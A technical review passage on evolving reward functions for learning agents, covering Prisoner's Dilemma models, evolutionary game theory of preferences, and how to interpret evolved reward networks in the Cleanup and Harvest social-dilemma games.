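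In each generation, individuals pair up at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the same partner for life. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by a larger amount *b*. If both cooperate, each gets *b* − *c*. If only one does, the cooperator gets −*c* (the "sucker's payoff") and the defector gets *b*. If both defect, both get 0. These material payoffs determine how many offspring an individual has. The individual learns instead from its reward function, which consists of four inherited numbers, one for each outcome, that can take any value.

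Each individual keeps a value *V* for cooperating and another for defecting. After a round in which it took action *a* and its partner took action *a′*, it updates only the value of the action it took:

$$V_{t+1}(a)=V_t(a)+\rho_t\,u(a,a')$$

Here *u(a, a′)* is the inherited reward for that outcome, and ρ_*t* is a learning rate that shrinks over the lifetime, so early rounds matter most. The probability of cooperating in the next round is

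$$p(C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\phi\,[V(C)-V(D)]}}$$

where φ sets how strongly the individual favours the action with the higher value. Note that *V* adds up rewards instead of averaging them. Any positive reward makes the action more likely next time, even if the other action would have brought a larger one.

This explains why a pure outcome, in which each player always does the same thing, is stable only if both players find it rewarding. Suppose both nearly always cooperate, and let δ be the small probability that one of them defects. Close to this point, the equations for long-run learning reduce to

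$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-\phi\,u(C,C)\,\delta$$

If mutual cooperation has a positive reward, δ shrinks and the player returns to cooperating, whereas a negative reward makes δ grow and the player drift away. The reward for exploiting the partner doesn't appear in the equation because a player who almost never defects almost never updates the value of defecting. The same argument applies to the other player and to the other three outcomes, so an outcome is unstable if its reward is negative for even one player.

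An individual whose reward is 1 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting its partner can therefore still settle into cooperating, if the early rounds happen to go that way. Adding 10 to all four rewards would make every outcome rewarding, so the individual could learn any of them. The same change would make no difference to an agent that finds the policy with the highest total reward in an unending task. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the signs of the rewards in these results mean the same thing for a different learner.

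### Four types in competition

Dridi and Akçay sort reward functions by their signs because the signs matter so much. There are 16 possible patterns of plus and minus. The table lists the ones they discuss most, including Realistic, which has a zero.

| Type | Both cooperate | Cooperates, partner defects | Defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
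| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Avoid Sucker's Payoff | + | − | + | + |
| Matcher | + | − | − | + |
| Pareto | + | − | − | − |
| Anti-Cooperation | − | + | + | + |
| Compliant | + | + | + | + |

The first analysis was of a contest between the Realistic, Other-regard, Selfish and Manipulator reward functions. Realistic rewards have the same signs as the material payoffs. Other-regard makes an outcome rewarding exactly when the partner gains from it, which in this game means whenever the agent itself cooperates.

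*Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016 preprint) lists the stable outcomes for every pairing. Two Realistic individuals can end up cooperating or defecting, depending on chance in the early rounds. Two individuals with Other-regard always end up cooperating. A Selfish individual always learns to defect. A Realistic partner then learns to defect too, while a partner with Other-regard keeps cooperating and loses *c* every round. A Manipulator does badly against a Selfish partner because both of its actions bring punishment. It keeps switching between them, and the partner benefits whenever the Manipulator cooperates.

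Selfish rewards are never evolutionarily stable in this contest. Realistic individuals can invade a Selfish population because they defect against Selfish partners but sometimes cooperate with each other. Realistic rewards are stable when the benefit of cooperation is low enough relative to its cost, and Manipulator rewards are also stable under some conditions. Other-regard loses to each of the other three when only the two compete, and survives only in mixed populations that include Realistic.

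Other-regard, an unconditional concern for a partner, can spread only if it makes selfishly motivated partners noticeably more cooperative. Let *q_RR* be the chance that two Realistic partners end up cooperating, and *q_RO* the chance that a Realistic individual ends up cooperating with an Other-regard partner. A rare newcomer with Other-regard always loses *c* and receives *b* only if its partner cooperates, so its average payoff is *q_RO* *b* − *c*. The Realistic residents average *q_RR*(*b* − *c*). If *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *q_RR* = 0.5, the newcomer does better only if *q_RO* is above 0.6. If *b* = 2 and the other values stay the same, *q_RO* must be above 0.75.

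### With four free numbers

Four hand-picked types are a very small set, so Dridi and Akçay then let all four numbers evolve freely. In their simulation, they repeatedly introduced a mutant reward function and used population genetics to calculate whether it would replace the existing one in a population of 2,000. Each pair played 150 rounds.

Six sign patterns each accounted for more than 10% of the time: Selfish, Avoid Sucker's Payoff, Manipulator, Matcher, Pareto and Anti-Cooperation. Dridi and Akçay call four of these conditionally cooperative because they reward mutual cooperation and punish being exploited. When cooperation brought little benefit, Avoid Sucker's Payoff dominated. As the ratio *b*/*c* rose, the other three cooperative patterns could displace it, and cooperation became more common. Selfish still accounted for about 15% to 20% of the time at every ratio, and it was the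 most common pattern at high ratios.

The average reward was highest for mutual defection, followed by exploiting the partner, mutual cooperation, and being exploited. Mutual defection ranks third by material payoff. The average combines patterns that reward mutual defection with patterns that punish it, so it may not resemble any population that existed during the search.

The number of rounds and the size of mutations also affected the outcome, though neither has anything to do with motives. When Dridi and Akçay cut the game to 10 rounds, Selfish became the most common pattern at every ratio. Conditional cooperators no longer had time to learn to defect against Selfish partners, whereas Selfish individuals have only one thing to learn. Both Avoid Sucker's Payoff and Matcher can invade a Selfish population, but Avoid Sucker's Payoff differs from Selfish in one sign and Matcher differs in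 two. Because small mutations are more common than large ones, Avoid Sucker's Payoff did most of the invading.

### With a formula for social motives

Dridi and Akçay then repeated the search with a formula in place of the four free numbers. Using *a*, *m* and *g* for its coefficients, to avoid confusion with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, it is

$$u=\pi_i+a\,\pi_j+m(\pi_i+c+k)(\pi_j+c+k)+g\,|\pi_i-\pi_j|$$

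where π_*i* and π_*j* are the material payoffs of the individual and its partner. The coefficient *a* is additive regard, the same amount for each unit the partner receives. The coefficient *m* is multiplicative regard, which makes the partner's payoff count for more when the individual is also doing well. A negative *g* is a dislike of unequal payoffs. All three can range from −1 to 1, and *k* is a constant that the researchers set.

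At low ratios of benefit to cost, *a* and *g* were negative on average and *m* was close to 0. Dridi and Akçay describe this as a combination of competitive preferences and inequity aversion. Above a threshold ratio, the search found multiplicative other-regard, with *m* rising suddenly to about 0.5 while *a* and *g* moved closer to 0 but stayed negative.

The formula can produce a pattern that the search over free numbers also found. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *a* and *g* both −0.3, and *m* = 0, it gives 0.7 for mutual cooperation, −2.5 for being exploited, 1.4 for exploiting and 0 for mutual defection. These have the same signs as the raw payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. Even a slightly positive *m* makes mutual defection rewarding, which changes the pattern to Avoid Sucker's Payoff, the dominant pattern at low ratios in both searches. The researchers classed this pattern as conditional cooperation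 when they were describing four numbers, but when the coefficients were labelled as social motives, they interpreted the averages in the same conditions as rivalry and inequity aversion.

Even the labels on the coefficients can be misleading. If *m* is 0, one more unit for the partner changes the individual's reward by *a* + *g* when the individual is behind and by *a* − *g* when it is ahead. If *a* and *g* are both −0.3, the reward falls by 0.6 when the individual is behind and doesn't change when it is ahead. By the signatures in the previous section, this is aversion to having less but not to having more, although *g* by itself looks like a dislike of both.

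At high ratios the two searches differ more seriously. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1, *k* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, and leaving out the small negative terms, the rewards are 81 for mutual cooperation, 23 for exploiting, 12 for being exploited and 4.5 for mutual defection. All four are positive, which is the Compliant pattern that dominated at high ratios. A Compliant individual can learn any outcome, including being exploited. As this regard for others evolved, mutual defection became rarer and one-sided cooperation replaced it, but mutual cooperation did not become more common.

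The constant *k* helps to produce this result. Dridi and Akçay added *c* + *k* to each payoff so that the product would always be positive, so a positive *m* raises all four rewards. If *k* were 0, an exploited individual's adjusted payoff would be −*c* + *c* = 0, and the product would be zero whenever only one partner cooperated. The same *m* would then give rewards of 59, 10, −1 and 0.5, so being exploited would be punished and the pattern would again be Avoid Sucker's Payoff. Dridi and Akçay ran the search with *k* at 2 and 5, and we do not know what value of *m* would evolve with *k* at 0. But a constant chosen for mathematical convenience can clearly determine whether an "other-regarding" reward function tolerates exploitation.

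The value of 0.5 also means something different from the weight *w* = 0.5 in the empathy formula. In the example with *b* = 10, each extra unit for the partner raises an exploited individual's reward by 1 and a mutual cooperator's reward by 6. Comparisons with human empathy should use these effects instead of the coefficients.

The formula can produce all 16 sign patterns, but some occupy much more of the parameter space than others, and random mutations find these larger regions more easily. The formula a search uses therefore affects which motive the researcher reports, even when it can produce every pattern.

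Offering only one alternative to selfishness has a stronger effect. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) also studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but let a selfish learning rule compete with just one rival, which tries to equalise payoffs when they are far apart and to raise the total when they are close. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, compared with most pairs in which one learner used the rival rule. Selfish learning lost when learning rules evolved slowly relative to the strategies that players learned, but won when the two changed at a similar pace. This is good evidence that selfish learning can be unstable, but much weaker evidence for fairness in particular, because the candidates did not include conditional cooperation without any interest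 in equality.

The checks on form follow from these cases:

- Include the plain fitness reward among the candidates, along with at least one social motive other than the one of interest.
- Before running the search, draw reward functions at random from the set and count how many already fit the proposed description. If 60% of random draws look "empathic", an empathic winner is unremarkable.
- Work out the reward for every important situation, and name the motive from those numbers, not from the labels on the coefficients.
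- Change the constants and the size of mutations, and see whether the description survives.
- If possible, repeat the search with a less restrictive form. A motive that appears only when the formula has a term for it needs a more cautious name.

### When selection favours plain self-interest

Economists have studied a closely related question since the early 1990s, using what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. In their models, individuals act on inherited preferences but reproduce according to material payoffs. Preferences and payoffs are separate in the same way as reward and fitness, although most models assume individuals reason their way to an equilibrium instead of learning by trial and error. The main result concerns whether individuals can tell what their partners want.

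A preference can benefit its holder when others can see it. If proposers in the ultimatum game know that a responder hates unfair offers, they will offer more. If they don't know, the responder gives up money by refusing unfair offers and doesn't get better ones in return. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when preferences are hidden and society forms many subgroups, preferences for one's own material payoff are stable in essentially any standard environment. These preferences can be unstable when everyone's preferences are visible.

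Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither player could gain by changing their action alone. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, while efficiency requires mutual cooperation. They also found that when preferences are visible only some of the time, a rare but fully revealing signal may be enough to destabilise an otherwise stable equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often players receive it.

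Agents in a reward search can rarely see each other's reward functions directly. But if they stay together and keep learning, their behaviour reveals something about what rewards them. In Dridi and Akçay's model, pairs stay together for life, which is one reason rewards that depart from fitness can succeed.

### When like meets like

Selection can also favor preferences that are not purely self-interested when individuals with the same preferences meet more often than chance would produce. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this with an index σ. It is the chance that an individual with the common preference meets another with that preference, minus the chance that an individual with a rare new preference meets one with the common preference, in the limit as the new preference becomes vanishingly rare. σ is 0 with random pairing and 1/2 between siblings. If an experimenter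 fills each simulated world with copies of a single candidate, a new reward function never meets the old one and σ is 1. Searches that score a reward network shared by a whole group, as Wang and colleagues did, have a σ close to 1.

Alger and Weibull found that, with hidden preferences, evolution favours a particular mixture of self-interest and morality:

$$u_\kappa(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

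Here π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff if the other person also played *x*. The stable degree of morality κ equals σ. With random pairing, the formula reduces to plain self-interest, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo. With σ = 1, the formula favours whatever would be best if everybody did it.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 3, exploiting 7 and being exploited 2. Individuals with κ up to 1/4 always defect, as selfish ones do. At 1/2, the value for siblings, they cooperate two-thirds of the time, and from 2/3 upwards they always cooperate. A reward function could therefore include a mild moral term that has no effect on behaviour in this game, and selection would neither favour nor disfavour it.

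This motive also differs from altruism. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people earn something only if they choose different actions, with 2 for whoever takes the first action and 1 for whoever takes the second. If everybody else always takes the first action, a full altruist takes the second, so that both earn something. A fully moral individual in Alger and Weibull's sense chooses at random, because that is the best rule for everybody to follow. A reward function whose only inputs are the two actual payoffs cannot express this motive, because the motive depends on π(*x*, *x*), a payoff that may never occur. If like meets like in the search but the reward functions have only payoffs as inputs, the search might return altruism as the nearest available substitute. The two motives satisfy the same first-order condition at some equilibria, so the substitute could work quite well.

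Theorists dispute how general the result is. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central theorem and a repair, and shows that the result fails if populations can settle on mixed equilibria. In that case, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) studied populations divided into groups and found a combination of self-interest, the moral motive and regard for other group members. So theory predicts some departure from self-interest when similar individuals tend to interact with each other, but what kind depends on the model's details.

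Alger and Weibull predict that individuals who can recognise members of their own group will show morality towards them and pure self-interest towards everyone else. A reward function that doesn't receive group membership as an input must apply the same degree of morality to everyone, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the search found a general concern for others when it was unable to express favouritism.

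### Inequity aversion in a bargaining game

In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell found that inequity aversion won even when players were paired at random and couldn't see each other's preferences. In the game, two players divide 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 without knowing the other's choice. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fairminded players follow the Fehr–Schmidt formula with both coefficients at 0.25.

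Each pair plays 50 rounds. Players start with random beliefs about what their partner will demand, count the partner's past demands, and choose whatever is best given those counts. Averaged over 100,000 simulated pairings, a selfish player earned 228 units against a selfish partner, while a fairminded player earned 236. Against a fairminded partner, the figures were 223 and 234. Fairminded players did better against both types of partner, so they eventually take over under any process in which higher payoffs mean faster growth. In 1,000 simulations with populations of 200, they took over 990 times, and in the other 10, they started out very rare.

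Fairminded players gain their advantage through learning, as each player responds to what the other has been demanding. Neither needs to see the other's preferences. A fairminded player will demand 2.5 only when very sure that the partner will demand 7.5, so when a mixed pair settled on an unequal split, it usually favoured the fairminded player (7.2% of runs against 2.1%). Two fairminded players also settled faster than two selfish ones, after an average of 2.8 rounds compared with 6.1, and wasted less on incompatible demands.

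Torsell names two of the result's narrow assumptions: the population contains only these two types, and everybody's fitness depends on this one game. Inequity aversion might lose in a different game or against conditional cooperators. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the unequal demands were 4 and 6. Two fairminded players then earned an average of 223, and players in every other pairing averaged 222, after rounding.

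Another limit is that Torsell fixed the aversion coefficient at 0.25, not far from human averages, instead of letting it evolve. In an appendix that compares five levels of aversion from 0 to 1, the most averse players earned the most against every kind of partner. If the coefficient could evolve within that range, selection would apparently push it to 1, a value Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible for people's aversion to having more than others. The model therefore supports the claim that disliking inequality can be useful to a learner, but it does not reproduce how strongly people dislike it.

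For the selection rule, the checks are:

- State whose success determines the score: the individual's, the pair's or the group's.
- Calculate σ, or at least estimate how often a new reward function meets copies of itself. In small populations with local reproduction, neighbours may be relatives even if nobody designed it that way.
- Note how long partners stay together and whether they can adapt to each other, since that can make hidden preferences partly visible.
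- Compare the length of a life with the time agents need to learn, and rerun the search with longer and shorter lives.
- Predict the result from theory before looking at it. If the search scored whole groups, some regard for others was likely from the start, and only finer details, such as a change of sign at equality, can support a claim about a particular human drive.

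## Reading the weights of a small evolved reward network

When a reward network has only a few weights, a researcher can write out the function it computes and compare it with a drive formula. The clearest published case is the search by Wang and colleagues, whose reward networks had 14 adjustable numbers each. They evolved these networks in two games from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), where a hand-written dislike of inequality had already produced cooperation. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution would arrive at such a dislike by itself. The published description of the evolved weights suggests that it did not, even though the networks did about as well as the hand-written rule.

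### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. It can also fire a beam at another agent, which lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only when a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water, and at that level no apples grow. Every episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent does best when the others clean, but no apples grow if none of them do.

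In Harvest, which has no river, the chance that an apple grows back on an empty square depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 0.5% per step with one, 2% with two, and 5% with three or more. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the patch never grows back. The group does best by eating slowly, but if one agent leaves an apple, another may eat it.

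### The hand-written rule

Hughes and colleagues started from the Fehr–Schmidt formula. As the running total of each agent *j*'s payoffs, they used a smoothed reward *e_j* that fades over time:

$$e_j^t=\eta\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t$$

Wang and colleagues later set η to 0.975. At that value an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps, and an agent that eats one apple every ten steps has a smoothed reward of around 4. With five players, the hand-written reward is

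$$r_i-\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

The two penalties worked in different games. Aversion to being ahead (β) led groups to cooperate in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently did a lot of cleaning. An agent that has just eaten is penalized until the others catch up, and cleaning the river is the quickest way to help them do so. The aversion worked only when enough of the group had it, and it helped only slightly in Harvest.

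Aversion to being behind (α) did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, one averse agent out of five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that were eating too fast. The fines used up much of the group's gain.

Both benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. They concluded that inequity aversion works as an early warning because it immediately penalises the agent for behaviour that would harm the group much later. The fairness term makes up for the learner's difficulty in connecting its behaviour with the later harm, much as curiosity made up for the worm-eating bird's poor model of its world.

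Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, but these coefficients have to be converted before they can be compared with the human averages of about 0.47 and 0.33, because an agent incurs the penalties again at every step until the smoothed reward fades. With η at 0.975, one apple adds a total of 40 to the smoothed reward, summed over time. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 for an apple worth 1. Measured per apple, this β is several times the human average and exceeds the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible.

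### Evolving the reward

Wang and colleagues kept the smoothed rewards but replaced the two penalties with a small neural network:

$$u_i=v_1\max(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}+b_1,\,0)+v_2\max(\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{e}+b_2,\,0)$$

The agent's total reward is its ordinary reward plus *u_i*. The vector **e** holds the smoothed rewards of all five players, with the agent's own always listed first. Each of the two hidden units adds a bias to a weighted sum of these five inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ combine the two units' outputs. The network therefore has ten first-layer weights, two biases and two output weights.

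The researchers kept 50 policy networks in one population and the reward networks in another. For each episode, they drew five policies at random and gave them all the same reward network. A policy's fitness was its own agent's return, and a reward network's fitness was the total return of the five agents. Successful networks replaced unsuccessful ones, and mutations changed individual reward weights by 0.1.

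New policies also inherited what earlier ones had learned, so a new reward network trained agents that had already trained under other reward networks. The search therefore favoured rewards that improved a partly trained population, and these may not be the best rewards for training agents from scratch.

Without a reward network, groups collected a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, roughly what five agents get if they all eat as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected by that agent's own return, made no difference in Cleanup and helped moderately in Harvest. This is close to what the theory in the previous section predicts when partners meet at random.

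Two arrangements did much better. In one, the researchers grouped cooperative agents together and gave each agent its own reward network. In the other, they formed groups at random, and all five players in a group shared a reward network selected by the group's return. Both arrangements performed about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion reward. Grouping cooperative agents without reward networks did no better than the baseline. The error bands show variation across agents in the population, not across repeated searches, so the results cannot support a finer ranking.

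Wang and colleagues also tried feeding the network each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward. This was generally worse and less stable, probably because the agents' expectations were inaccurate until they had learned a good deal.

### Why equal scores do not show equal motives

A more recent experiment shows how little we can infer about a reward function from the group's score. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents with several hand-written social rewards in their own versions of the two games, using five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Their benevolent agents received a bonus proportional to the average smoothed reward of the others, with no term for equality. The table gives average returns per episode over eight runs.

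| Reward | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, group total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples and fines only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |

Benevolence produced a higher group return than inequity aversion in both games. The Harvest figure for inequity aversion is negative because agents fired at each other, and it varied so much between runs that the average means little. A search that selects for group return could therefore match the hand-written rule without finding anything like fairness.

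How a group divides its apples is more informative. The benevolent groups in Cleanup split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest agents doing 96% of the cleaning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found a similar split between motives, with altruism encouraging agents to contribute and a preference for equality leading them to do so mutually. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, equality tended to be lower in Cleanup than in Harvest even when the group total was high, which fits benevolence. But in Harvest, their shared networks produced very equal returns, whereas Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents left the poorest with almost nothing. Simple benevolence is therefore a better guess for the Cleanup networks than for the Harvest ones.

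Some of the gain in Harvest may not be social. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a bonus for their *own* smoothed reward and no information about anyone else. The group total in Harvest rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent did better than under any social reward they tested. Wang and colleagues' network could have used its first input in the same way.

### The weights

Wang and colleagues examined the final shared networks that used recent rewards. In Cleanup, one output weight evolved to nearly zero, leaving a single working unit. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. The biases showed a similar pattern. The first-layer weights were arbitrary but positive.

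The researchers concluded that Cleanup needed only a simple reward, in which an agent is rewarded when others are, and that Harvest perhaps needed a more complex one to keep other agents from over-exploiting the apples. They didn't mention fairness in this interpretation, but when they introduced the network, they wrote that its output weights correspond approximately to a linear combination of the two inequity aversion coefficients. A reader who combines that remark with the equal scores could easily conclude that evolution had rediscovered inequity aversion.

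The size of an output weight means little without the incoming weights of its unit. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes two changes that never affect what a network of this kind computes: swapping the units, and multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number while dividing its output weight by the same number. For example, a unit with incoming weights of 1 and an output weight of 0.05 is equivalent to one with incoming weights of 0.05, an output weight of 1 and a bias 0.05 times as large. The signs of the weights are more reliable, because this rescaling never changes them. The near-zero output weight in Cleanup probably means its unit has little effect, since only very large incoming weights could compensate, and mutation changed weights by only 0.1 at a time.

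### Two units cannot express Fehr–Schmidt fairness

Wang and colleagues did not test the fairness label against the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but it can be tested with a little geometry. The formula's reward bends wherever the agent's *e* equals another player's. With four other players, there are four such places: *e*₁ = *e*₂, *e*₁ = *e*₃, *e*₁ = *e*₄ and *e*₁ = *e*₅, where player 1 is the agent. A hidden unit bends in only one place, where its weighted sum plus bias crosses zero.

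Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer needs at least one unit for each bend in the function it computes. By their theorem, a network needs at least four hidden units to compute one of the two aversions alone and six to compute both. Wang and colleagues' networks had two, so the search could not have found the five-player formula, however useful it was. Its absence is therefore no evidence that evolution disfavours fairness.

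The nearest thing two units can express is a comparison with the average of the others, *ē*:

$$-\alpha\max(\bar e-e_1,0)-\beta\max(e_1-\bar e,0)$$

This motive is coarser than Fehr–Schmidt inequity aversion because it compares the agent's payoff only with the average. If the agent has 4 and the others have 0, 0, 8 and 8, the average is also 4 and the penalty is zero, whereas the full Fehr–Schmidt penalty with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 would be 1.5. A similar motive has support in research on humans. Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, explained a wide range of laboratory results by assuming that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing.

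To make this comparison, each unit must weight the agent's own reward and the others' rewards with opposite signs. The first unit needs −1 for the agent and +1/4 for each of the others, and the second needs the reverse. The output weights are −α and −β, both negative. The network could also make the comparison with output weights of opposite sign, as in Harvest, if one unit had a bias large enough to keep it always active. Output weights of −(α + β) and +β would then give the same penalties plus a constant. But each unit would still need first-layer weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues describe those weights as positive.

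Two units would also have been enough to represent a motive that reproduces one feature of human play. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. People cleaned more and earned more when they could identify each other and see who had cleaned than when they were anonymous. A reward based only on how payoffs are distributed does not explain this difference. The researchers reproduced it with agents that received a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a smaller penalty for cleaning more. This formula has the same form as the comparison above, but it compares cleaning instead of reward. Wang and colleagues' search could not have found it, because the reward network received no record of who had cleaned.

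### What positive weights compute

If every first-layer weight is positive, each unit responds to a weighted total of everyone's recent reward, including the agent's own. In Cleanup, where only one unit mattered, the reward then rises with this total as long as the output weight is positive. Such a reward increases when apples are eaten, regardless of how equally they are shared. This is closer to human concern for the group's total welfare than to a dislike of inequality. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) found that participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs than about reducing differences. However, they were especially willing to make sacrifices for whoever had least, while a weighted total gives the poorest player no special treatment.

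Harvest allows a more interesting shape. Suppose all ten first-layer weights are 0.05, the biases are 0.5 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. Writing *S* for the sum of the five smoothed rewards, the network computes

$$u=\max(0.05S+0.5,\,0)-2\max(0.05S-1,\,0)$$

The first unit is active from the start, and the second switches on when *S* passes 20. The reward is 0.5 when nobody has eaten recently, rises to 1.5 at *S* = 20, and falls back to 0.5 at *S* = 40. A steady *S* of 20 corresponds to the group eating one apple every two steps, or 500 in an episode. The reward is therefore highest when the group eats at a moderate pace. That would discourage stripping the patches, as Wang and colleagues suggest the Harvest reward does, but the reward does not depend on who gets the apples. It is 1.5 whether each player has a smoothed reward of 4 or one player has 20 and the rest have nothing.

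These numbers are invented to fit the published pattern of signs, and other values would fit it too. If the positive output weight belonged to the unit with the negative bias, the reward would fall first and then rise.

In Harvest, agents with the shared networks fired less than agents with individually selected ones, which gives this reading some support. A hit takes 50 off the target's smoothed reward, which usually lowers a positively weighted total, so an agent rewarded for a higher total has a reason not to shoot. A hand-written aversion to being behind gives an agent a reason to shoot, since hitting a richer neighbour closes the gap. The agents with shared networks may also have had less to punish, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

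Positive input weights still allow some kinds of comparison between the agent's reward and others'. Suppose the first unit has weights of 0.1 for the agent and 0.3 for each of the others, the second has 0.5 and 0.1, and the output weights are 1 and −1. While both units are active, *u* falls by 0.4 for each unit of the agent's own smoothed reward and rises by 0.2 for each unit of another's, which is an extreme form of self-denial. Reversing the output weights produces rivalry instead. Both cases fit the published description of the Harvest weights, although selection by group return makes rivalry unlikely.

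Positive weights do rule out a change of sign at equality, the signature of inequity aversion. For the sign to change at equality, the neighbour's reward at the switching point would have to rise with the agent's own reward. In a unit with positive weights, it falls as the agent's reward rises.

Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary first-layer values to random matching, which left little pressure to specialise the weights because the other players changed from one episode to the next. This explains the four weights on the other players well. It also means that the networks probably fail another Fehr–Schmidt test, in which moving a unit of reward between two richer players should make no difference, because they weight those players differently. But random matching does not explain the agent's own weight, since its own reward was always the first input. If comparing itself with the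 others had been useful, selection could have pushed that weight below zero.

### The weights that would settle it

The paper shows distributions of the output weights and biases but gives only a verbal summary of the first layer. Four further pieces of information would decide between the readings:

- All 14 numbers from the same network, since separate distributions do not show which values occur together. A negative weight on the agent's own reward alongside positive weights on the others' would make a comparison with the average possible again.
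- The combined slope for each player, *v*₁*w*₁*ⱼ* + *v*₂*w*₂*ⱼ*, where both units are active. Positive slopes for everyone would mean concern for the total. A negative slope for the agent and positive slopes for the others would mean self-denial.
- The smoothed rewards that agents actually experienced. If the total in Harvest never reached the point where the second unit switches on, that unit had no effect on what they learned.
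- The starting values of the first-layer weights. If the researchers drew them from positive numbers, small mutations may have left them positive without any help from selection. The final network would compute the same function either way, but its positive signs would then be weak evidence about which motives evolution favours.

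## Probing reward networks too large to read

The reward networks evolved for Cleanup and Harvest had 14 adjustable numbers each, while the reward network of Zheng and colleagues has tens of thousands. It passes each observation through 16 image filters and a layer of 64 units into a 64-unit memory layer, which alone has over 32,000 weights. This function is too large to compare with a drive formula by reading it, so a researcher has to experiment on the network by changing its inputs and recording the reward it outputs.

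A large network is hard to read partly because it may spread one fact, such as a neighbour's hunger, over dozens of units that also respond to other things, so no single weight shows how hunger affects the reward. The reward can also depend on the past. Zheng and colleagues' network receives every observation, action, task reward and end of episode in the agent's life so far, and its memory layer carries a summary from each step to the next. The same situation can therefore bring different rewards at different times, and a graph of reward against a neighbour's food is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what happened beforehand. Finally, a reward function found by search contains guidance for learning as well as goals, and the two are easy to confuse.

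### Rewards that change over a life

In the Random ABC task, an agent moves around a room of 5 by 5 squares that contains three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 10 steps, and a life has 50 episodes. For each life, the experimenters draw each object's task reward at random and then keep it fixed. The reward lies between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

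B is never worth visiting, while A turns out better than C in 37.5% of lives. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, and one that always chose the better of A and C would average about 0.40, so the agent benefits from trying both early on. The policy has no memory of earlier episodes beyond what it has learned, so the reward network has to keep track of which objects the agent has tried.

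To see what the network had learned, Zheng and colleagues examined a lifetime in which objects A, B and C were worth 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and added up the learned reward along a path to each one. In the first episode, the reward favoured going to A. In the second, it favoured whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried. By the third, the agent had tried both, and the reward favoured A. The path to B brought a negative reward throughout.

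Suppose the three objects are neighbours who differ in how much food they share. A researcher who looked only at early episodes would find a reward for approaching strangers and might call it sociability. A few episodes later, the reward for approaching most of the neighbours would have disappeared.

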